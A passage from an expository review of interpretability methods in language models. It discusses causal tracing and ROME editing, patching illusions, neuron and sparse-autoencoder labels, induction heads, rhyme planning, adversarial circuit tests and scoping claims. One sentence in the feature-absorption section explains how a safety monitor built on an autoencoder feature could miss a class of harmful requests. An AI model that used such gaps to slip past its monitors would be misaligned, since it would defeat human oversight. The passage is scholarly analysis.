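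Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, report a similar pattern. They trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs, and compared an ordinary network with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. They measured overlap as the number of shared items divided by the number of items in either list. The overlap was 0.16 for the ten top-ranked groups of connections and 0.67 for the top-ranked attention heads, compared with about 0.20 for heads drawn at random. On near misses, where the two networks did not both find the right step, the overlap between connections was no longer clearly above chance, while the overlap between heads was still 0.55. But this is one synthetic task, and heads that rank highly in both networks may not do the same thing in each.

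## Claims that a component stores a fact or represents a concept

Researchers have published many claims about what a component stores or represents, for example that a layer stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, or that a neuron represents song titles. Such a claim predicts more than that the component matters. If a neuron represents song titles, it should be active for song titles and for little else. Later tests have contradicted or narrowed several of the best-known claims.

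### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. They used a form of activation patching that they called causal tracing. For example, the model normally completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually got the answer wrong. They then restored activations from the run without noise, one token and layer at a time.

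Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 for the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues held the MLPs at that token to their corrupted values, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so those layers seemed to act through the MLPs.

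"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that the middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and output its properties, and that attention heads later copy the relevant property to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

To test this, they edited the weights with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one matrix $W$ in an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key vector for a subject into a value vector with information about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds the subject's key $k_*$ and a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris", and replaces the matrix with

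$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The new matrix turns $k_*$ into exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, keeps the disturbance to other keys small.

After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of 7,500 cases, and on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Edits generalized best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject, where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

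### Edits that work in other layers

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They used the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and 652 facts that the model answered correctly. For each fact, they made ROME edits at nine layers and scored each edit by the fraction it achieved of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. For example, an edit that raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.82 would score $0.72/0.90 = 0.8$.

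If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work better for facts that tracing places there. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 could change them.

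These figures are partly due to how rarely ROME fails. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% may come from the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variance remained unexplained. It helped most on an artificial task that copied the tracing set-up, in which the edit had to make the model produce the true answer from a noisy prompt.

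Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing and editing measure different things, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing measures where the model carries information about the answer while processing a prompt, and editing measures where changing the weights best alters the answer. An edit to layer 6 may succeed by overriding what layers 16 to 20 add later.

This defence protects the tracing results, but it removes the support that Meng and colleagues had drawn from editing. If an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't hold the fact, ROME's success doesn't show that the edited layer held it. Their own conjecture has the same consequence, since it implies that a researcher could write a fact into a middle layer that had never contained it. There is still good evidence that the middle MLP layers help the model recall facts when it processes the end of the subject's name, but less support for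 the more specific claim that those layers store the facts.

### Directions that matter only when patched

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, suggested how an edit could work in a layer that never held the fact. They began with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input $x$, its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

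$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the network is processing the number 1, and a researcher patches in the activation from the number 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The two inputs differ along this direction only because the first unit differs by 4. But moving the activation along the direction adds 2 to each of the first two units, so the hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has switched on a pathway that is normally dormant. Because patching the third unit would have given the same output, the researcher could easily conclude that the network uses the patched direction to represent its input.

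Large models offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so the layer's output must ignore at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity. Makelov and colleagues looked at the eighth MLP layer in the Mary-and-John task, because Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. They trained a direction so that patching it would make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order, and then repeated the procedure in the residual stream:

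| Patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher than the right one on average. Patching one direction in the MLP layer cut the right name's lead in score by almost half, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it. One possible explanation is that the layer normally contains two signals about the order of the names, and these signals cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating heads would need such a pair.

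They also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of rank-one edit ROME makes. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in so many layers.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. They helped develop the method for training such directions, and they think the results reflect the ordinary way networks spread information over many neurons. Activations naturally vary in directions that later parts of the network ignore, so a correct direction will often include some of that variation.

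Wu and colleagues also tried to show that the test for an illusion rejects correct answers. In that test, Makelov and colleagues delete the ignored part of a direction, patch again, and suspect an illusion if the effect mostly disappears. When Wu and colleagues applied the test to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the signal, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure depends on whether a direction's length is restored after deleting part of it has shortened it. Wu and colleagues left it short, and they expected that restoring the length, as the original code does, would make the result even worse. Restoring it actually gives the full 5, so the third unit passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because only one direction in this toy network affects the output. So the test can't distinguish the two directions, whether or not the length is restored. It is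 more informative in GPT-2, where hundreds of directions affect the MLP layer's output.

Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that only 4.2% of answers flipped. They often see rates of around 85% in their own work and interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that the logit difference is a better measure, since several components perform this function and three with the same effect would together flip the answer reliably.

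Part of this dispute is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues are right that the direction can change the model's preference. But someone who says that the layer represents the order of the names usually means that the model relies on the layer to track that order, and the result for the whole layer is evidence against that. Sutter and colleagues' extra neuron for the subject's gender made a linear map misleading in the same way.

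### Neurons that change meaning with the text

Studying single neurons avoids the need to train a direction, but someone still has to decide what each neuron represents. A common method is to read the passages on which it is most active. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Neuron 221 in its last layer seemed to have a clear meaning, but the meaning depended on the text:

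| Source of the sentences | What the most activating sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions on Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date and describe an event |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket or briefcase |

Many other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, but only 14% of the random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

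The annotators also looked at sentences that lay furthest along random directions in BERT's activations, and both found a pattern in 82% of those sets. So an obvious pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron is no evidence that the neuron is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each collection of text occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction will resemble one another. They also found directions along which particular words became steadily more or less common, but many of these trends held in only one collection.

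### Testing machine-written labels in both directions

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlating the predictions with the real values. About 1,700 explanations scored at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a random 300 of these to see whether the neuron was ever inactive on text that fit its explanation, or active on text that didn't.

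Both errors were common. On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the examples that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the examples on which the neurons were active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not for one about Thursday. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had said only that a high score meant the explanation covered most of the neuron's strongest activations. But a reader of the label "days of the week" would still expect the neuron to respond to Thursday.

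OpenAI's score missed these errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, the five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The score can reveal the mistake only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues instead generated examples from the label, so their test was much more likely to catch such errors.

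They also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's answers. For example, GPT-2 XL might complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their values with those from a sentence about 2000 should change the answer to "2001". Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations usually did no better than random ones, except in tasks about numbers. Neurons chosen because their activity correlated with the relevant words did much better, but it took hundreds of them, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

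Some explanations were too vague to test. One was "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should respond to 1995. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead, which would make it clear what each one predicts.

### Features that miss their own examples

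Sparse autoencoders are supposed to produce features that are easier to label than neurons. But their training can leave gaps in what a feature covers, through a process called feature absorption.

Suppose a model's activations contain one direction for words that start with S and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". On the word "short", the activation has a strength of 1 along both directions. An autoencoder could represent this with two dictionary entries, each with an activation of 1. If the training penalty is the sum of the activations, this gives a penalty of 2. Alternatively, the entry for "short" could point halfway between the two directions. A single activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ would then reconstruct the same vector with a lower penalty. Training therefore favours an entry for "short" that includes the first-letter information, and an entry for "starts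 with S" that stays inactive on "short".

A researcher who reads the top passages for the second entry might see "snake", "silver" and "summer", and label it "starts with S". The label fits those passages but wrongly predicts that the entry is active on "short". The model may have no such gap, because a probe could still read the first letter of "short" from the activations. A safety monitor that relied on an entry for harmful requests could likewise miss a common type of harmful request that had its own entry. As with neurons, the researcher has to test examples generated from the label to find such gaps.

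Features with gaps can still be useful. Lee and colleagues describe autoencoders trained on code. Strengthening the features for regular expressions (patterns for searching text) improved a model's performance on problems that required regular expressions. But the effects of such interventions vary between inputs, so better average performance doesn't show that a feature's label is accurate on every input.

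### Heads that fail to carry the operation

Researchers usually support a claim about a head's role with several kinds of evidence, which should make it safer than a claim based on top passages alone. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, published in June 2026, examined how far such evidence goes. The study used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and short problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. It asked four questions about the selected heads:

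- **Necessity:** does removing the head harm performance on one type of problem more than on others?
- **Decodability:** can a probe read information about the problem from the head's activation?
- **Reversal:** after an ablation, does restoring the head's activation on the same prompt repair the damage?
- **Transfer:** does moving the activation to a different prompt also move the operation, such as addition?

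In Qwen, removing five attention heads cut the probability of correct answers by a factor of about 6.5 on problems that involve adding and subtracting times, and did much less damage on other types of problem. Restoring the activation of the most important head while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing that head. A researcher might well have concluded that this head supplies the information about which operation to perform.

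The study then copied the head's activation from an addition problem into a matching subtraction problem. This made the answer that addition would give about 3.4 times more probable, but a control patch from another subtraction problem made it about 3.8 times more probable, so the first increase doesn't support the claim. The patch was carrying general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

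In eight of the main results, restoring a head or group of heads during the prompt repaired most of the damage. None of the eight passed the transfer test, where the patch either had almost no effect or had no more effect than the controls.

A failed transfer is evidence that a component lacks a role only if the test would have detected that role. The study checked this with a direction already known to carry a task. Adding this direction raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. The transfer tests on heads also had to override an explicit instruction, so they may have missed a real role. In a small network trained for the purpose, the method did override an instruction, but for only one of three seeds. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type.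 The study therefore shows that the first three kinds of evidence don't establish the fourth, but it doesn't show that the models lack a component that carries the operation.

### The dead salmon and random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability has a similar problem.

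Researchers can check for false positives with a null control, which means running their method on something that can't have the structure they are looking for. In 2018, Adebayo and others did this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network's answer. When they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, the maps could still look plausible. In 2025, Heap and others reported that sparse autoencoders find seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights, and a simple probe could partly tell the positive reviews from the negative ones.

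A random network has learned nothing about films, but it still turns different words into different vectors. If "wonderful" and "terrible" always produce different activations, a probe can learn to separate them. The difference between the activations comes from the text, and the probe learns what that difference means from the labelled examples.

A good score on random weights therefore undermines the claim that training taught the network a concept, but not the claim that the information is present. Suppose a probe reads sentiment with 80% accuracy from a trained network and 70% from a random copy. Sentiment is decodable from both, but only the extra ten points can support the claim that training taught the network to represent it. The trained network might still use sentiment in its answers, but the probe's score isn't good evidence either way. Similarly, Heap and others' result shows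 that finding features with sensible labels isn't enough to establish that the model learned them. It doesn't show that features in trained models are meaningless.

Comparing a trained network with random copies removes some false discoveries from probing and makes others look much weaker, but Méloux and colleagues call this "a very low bar". The comparison can show that a method finds structure where training put none, but not which of two plausible labels is right for a trained network. Controls within the trained network are often harder to pass. The random directions in BERT, the random neurons in GPT-2 XL and the control patches in Qwen all exposed problems that a comparison with random weights could have missed. Simpler methods are also useful comparisons, like the keyword search and trained classifiers that Shone and Dunlap compared with their neurons.

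Méloux and colleagues think the underlying problem is that researchers often ask questions with no unique answer. They propose to treat an explanation $e$ as a simplified model of the network, and to score it by its average error on a stated set of questions:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(q(\mathcal C),\, S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

Here $q(\mathcal C)$ is the true answer to a question $q$ about the network, such as how its output changes when someone replaces an activation. $S_e(q)$ is the answer predicted from the explanation, and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. Two researchers who choose different questions may correctly prefer different explanations.

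By this standard, Meng and colleagues' measurements were sound, because how much restoring a particular activation raises the probability of "Seattle" is a well-defined quantity. But "Where does the model store this fact?" has no single answer until someone specifies which experiments count. For some facts, tracing would point to layer 17, while an edit at layer 6 would work well.

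## Stating a claim's scope and searching for counterexamples

The claim that a model stores a fact in layer 17 is hard to test because it leaves out the experiment. Its author can fix this with a scope statement, which sets out the conditions under which the claim should hold. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to name the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they have in mind, and the explanations that their evidence can't tell apart. For a circuit, this comes to roughly eight items, filled in here for the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed:

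| Item | The Mary-and-John circuit |
|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | GPT-2 small, as OpenAI released it |
| Task | Give the name that occurs once a higher logit than the name that occurs twice |
| Inputs | Sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects |
| Positions | Each head acts at a stated token, such as "to" |
| Ablation | Every other head outputs its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names; MLP layers run normally |
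| Metric | Average logit difference |
| Share of the behaviour explained | 87% of 3.56 |
| Tolerance | Not stated |

A loose version of the claim is "GPT-2 small finds the right name with a circuit of 26 heads." A scoped version is "In GPT-2 small, on sentences from these 15 templates, 26 heads acting at the stated positions keep 87% of the average logit difference, give or take 5 percentage points, when every other head outputs its template average and the MLP layers run normally." The 5-point tolerance is invented for this example, but without a tolerance, nobody can tell whether a new measurement contradicts the claim. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) got 89.5% on 200 sentences of their own in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Most people would call that a replication, but they might disagree about whether 75% would count as one.

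The scoped claim is about an average, so it can be true even if the circuit fails on some sentences. The claim that the heads work by discarding the repeated name needs a separate test with its own inputs.

The inputs a claim covers need particular care, because a task with one name can involve several mechanisms. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided two-number addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number. For each type, Sun ranked the connections in the model Gemma-2-2B by how much they matter, then compared the rankings across types. With a rank correlation of 0.6 as the cutoff, the types fell into about five families, such as problems where the first number is longer and problems where the second is. The count depends on the cutoff, since at 0.4 there was only one family. But the model's accuracy also differed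 between families, in some cases by more than 20% when the longer number came second instead of first. Someone who writes about "the addition circuit" in this model should therefore say how many digits each number had.

Negative claims need a scope too, including the smallest effect the test could have found. Makou and colleagues found no sign that models copy rare and common words differently. They calculated that the smallest advantage their test had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also said they had not looked for specialization at particular token positions or in features inside a component.

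### Induction heads in small and large models

Induction heads are an example of a claim spreading beyond its scope. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, and each word is one token. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at "Lovelace" records that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head, in a later layer, attends to the position with that record and raises the logit for "Lovelace".

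In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They counted an attention head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raised that token's logit. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's prediction error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

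They studied 34 transformers and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads could form shifted the improvement as well. But ablations showed a causal role only in the small models, and the paper graded its evidence accordingly:

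| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where a model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it should answer "slow". Olsson and colleagues said they were using a different definition, but they also argued that induction heads help with some few-shot tasks. Later papers treated induction heads as the main mechanism of few-shot learning.

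Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs seem to carry a summary of the task. To find the function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples were useless, then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's score. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

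Few heads were among the top 2% on both measures, but heads that scored highly on one tended to score fairly highly on the other. So when Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads, they spared the top function vector heads, and vice versa. On 19 few-shot tasks, removing function vector heads did a lot of damage, while removing induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as much damage as removing random heads. On the 2022 measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew.

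This refutes the claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning in large models, but it only narrows the 2022 hypothesis, which was about a different measure. Even on that measure, finding that removing induction heads does more damage than removing one other kind of head doesn't show that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In the smallest models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, removing either kind of head had no more effect on the 2022 measure than removing random heads. That fits poorly with the strong causal evidence from other small models.

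Part of the few-shot result also follows from how Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads. A high function vector score means that a head helps with few-shot tasks, so sparing the high-scoring heads preserves ones already known to help. They used different tasks to choose the heads and to test them, which rules out overfitting to particular tasks but doesn't remove this advantage. When they removed induction heads without sparing any high-scoring ones, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads.

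Later work supports the narrower claims. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split between the two measures in three more models. The model that gained layers during training and the one that reuses its layers both relied more on induction heads than the model with an ordinary design. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguished heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or phrases. Without the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

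The case also shows why a scope statement should name the checkpoint, the stage of training at which the researcher saved the model. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, so labelling one of them an induction head could have been correct then but wrong for the finished model.

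### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presents case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. The researchers replaced the MLP layers with a network of more readable features and traced which features led to an output. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. Anthropic reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, so they can show that a mechanism exists on certain prompts but not how common it is.

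In the best-known case, the model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and followed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the final word and the words before it. The claim is that the model chooses the rhyming word first and then writes a line that leads up to it.

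Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that this evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of 20 pairs of rhymes, they took the average difference between activations on lines with one rhyme and lines with the other, and added it at the end of a new first line. Adding it at the line's last word changed the rhyme in all the models. Adding it at the line break, where Anthropic had found the plan, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

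If changing the activation at the first line's last word changes the rhyme, that is weak evidence of planning, because a model that only looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme would also change its answer. Maar and colleagues have better evidence. They gave each model only the second line, with its last word deleted, and asked it to fill in the gap. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have favoured that rhyme. Shared topics might explain some of this, since a poem whose first line ends in "night" is likely to mention light even without planning.

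Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reached a more negative conclusion about the Qwen-3 models, which were also among the 23. When they suppressed the features for one rhyme and boosted those for another, the 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme didn't make that rhyme any easier to reach than the words it would have written without the intervention. The larger models chose the rhyme in advance but did little to prepare for it. They did prepare over shorter distances, for example by writing "an" because "accountant" was coming next.

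The two papers tested different things about the second line, so both results can be right. Results can also depend on model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in Gemma-3 models of every size, but in Qwen3 and Llama-3 they detected it clearly only in the largest models. These results don't contradict the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned "rabbit", but anyone claiming that language models in general plan their rhymes has to specify which models, at which token, and whether planning includes preparing the rest of the line.

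### Looking for the worst inputs

Once a claim has a scope, critics can search inside it for counterexamples. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which three published circuits depart furthest from the full model. They measured the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$ and $q(t)$ is the circuit's. It is zero if the two always agree. If the model were certain of "Mary", a divergence of 7 would mean that the circuit gave "Mary" a probability of about 0.1%.

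For each circuit, the researchers paired each of 1,000 test inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs, making a million pairs. The replacement input supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. They also drew a million pairs in which the replacement matched the test input more closely, as in the original experiments. For the Mary-and-John task, matched sentences had the same place and object.

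| Circuit | Mean, any replacement | Worst, any replacement | Mean, matched | Worst, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Some of the failures with unmatched replacements reflect the ablation more than the circuit. In the worst case for the Mary-and-John circuit, Sean gives a basketball to someone, and the model's top answer is "Tiffany". The circuit's top answer is "them", which would fit the replacement sentence, where Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink. The same replacement sentence appears in five of the ten worst pairs.

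The matched results are harder to dismiss because they come from ordinary sentences for the task. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model predicts "Stephen" and the circuit predicts "Jacob". In all ten of the worst matched pairs the paper lists, the circuit predicts the repeated name, which is the mistake its heads are supposed to prevent. These cases contradict the claim that the circuit matches the model on every such sentence, but not a claim about the average. Only one matched pair in a thousand had a divergence above 3.85.

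The circuit did especially badly on sentences in which someone gave a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts, but they haven't found those parts. The Greater-Than circuit did much better, and even in its ten worst cases its top answer was an acceptable year. These are the worst cases in a random sample, so a search that optimized the sentences might find worse ones.

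### A sentence that should defeat the algorithm

A researcher can also use the claimed algorithm to design a sentence on which it should fail. If GPT-2 small discards any name that occurs twice, it should be unable to choose when both names do. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a second mention of Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The algorithm had correctly predicted a weakness, but the model still preferred the right name in most cases, which the algorithm doesn't explain.

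Nainani and colleagues ran both the model and the circuit on sentences of this kind, and on others that mention "Mary" three times:

| Times "Mary" appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model did worse with each extra mention of "Mary" but still favoured that name over "John". With two mentions, the average difference makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John". The circuit did better than the model, although it should have been unable to do the task at all.

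The circuit's success was an artifact of the test. The heads that detect repeated names can receive information from both the second "John" and the second "Mary". The original circuit includes only the connections from "John", because the original sentences had no second "Mary". Mean ablation therefore removed the information that "Mary" was also repeated, so the circuit detected only the repetition of "John", which was always the wrong answer. In the full model, several of these heads attended about equally to both names.

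Nainani and colleagues then searched for a circuit that would explain the model's behaviour on the new sentences, and they needed no new heads. Adding 10 connections from the second "Mary" to the original 110 brought the circuit's score down to 77% of the model's, and adding another 10 had much the same effect for the third "Mary". This supports the roles that Wang and colleagues gave the heads. However, the rule about discarding repeated names doesn't hold in general, because the model must have some way to choose between two repeated names. The order of the names matters, and one early head mostly attends to whichever came first, but the paper doesn't fully explain how the model chooses.

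The new sentences are counterexamples to the unscoped claim that GPT-2 small solves the task by discarding repeated names. They don't contradict the scoped claim, because none of the 15 templates repeats both names.

### What no failures in 300 inputs means

Suppose a researcher tests a claim on 300 random sentences from its stated distribution and it never fails. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-r)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

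$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099,$$

so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of inputs. To get the limit down to 0.1%, the researcher would need about 3,000.

The same reasoning applies to scores. The worst of 300 randomly sampled scores is, with 95% confidence, at least as bad as 99% of the distribution. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this rule. They warn that their million pairs come from only 1,000 test inputs and 1,000 replacements, so they suggest treating the pairs as 1,000 independent samples.

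The limit holds only for inputs drawn in the same way. If one sentence in 10,000 makes the claim fail, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including one, but a critic who knows what to look for can write as many as they like. The sample also provides no evidence about sentences outside the distribution. A million sentences drawn from the 15 templates would never include one with a second "Mary". A safety claim needs both random sampling and a deliberate search for counterexamples if someone might choose inputs to make it fail.

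### Shrinking the scope

One objection is that a researcher can escape any counterexample by narrowing the claim's scope, as Lakatos's mathematicians did when they excluded every solid that broke their rule. For example, after the results on kisses and necklaces, a defender of the Mary-and-John circuit could restrict the claim to the other objects.

A defender could logically exclude the two objects from the claim, but a written scope lets readers see how much the claim loses. The dataset had eight equally likely objects, so dropping two gives up a quarter of the sentences. Dropping them also wouldn't remove all the counterexamples, because sentences about a ring and a basketball are also among the ten worst matched pairs. The defender could exclude those objects too, but readers would see the claim shrink each time, until it no longer covered the inputs they care about.

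The defender should also have to test the narrower claim on new sentences, since it was narrowed to fit the old ones. A good restriction comes with a reason that someone can check. Besides excluding sentences with a second "Mary", Nainani and colleagues identified the missing connections and showed that adding them brought the circuit closer to the model. Yin and Steinhardt excluded few-shot learning in large models from what induction heads explain, but they named the heads that seem to be responsible instead, so other researchers could test that claim in other models. Nobody has yet given such a reason for the kiss and the necklace, so excluding them would only hide the failure.

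## Whether a mechanism recurs across training runs and models

The scope statement for the Mary-and-John circuit names one model, GPT-2 small as OpenAI released it. Many readers also want to know whether other models work the same way, and researchers can only find out by repeating some of the work. People use the word "replication" for at least four kinds of repetition, which test different claims:

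| What the researcher repeats | What changes | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The same code on the same model and data | Nothing, or only random choices in the analysis | The published numbers follow from the published method |
| The analysis on newly sampled inputs | The sentences | The finding doesn't depend on which sentences the researcher happened to draw |
| The training, with a new seed | The weights | This training recipe tends to produce the mechanism |
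| The analysis on another model | The architecture, size or training text | The mechanism occurs in a wider class of models |

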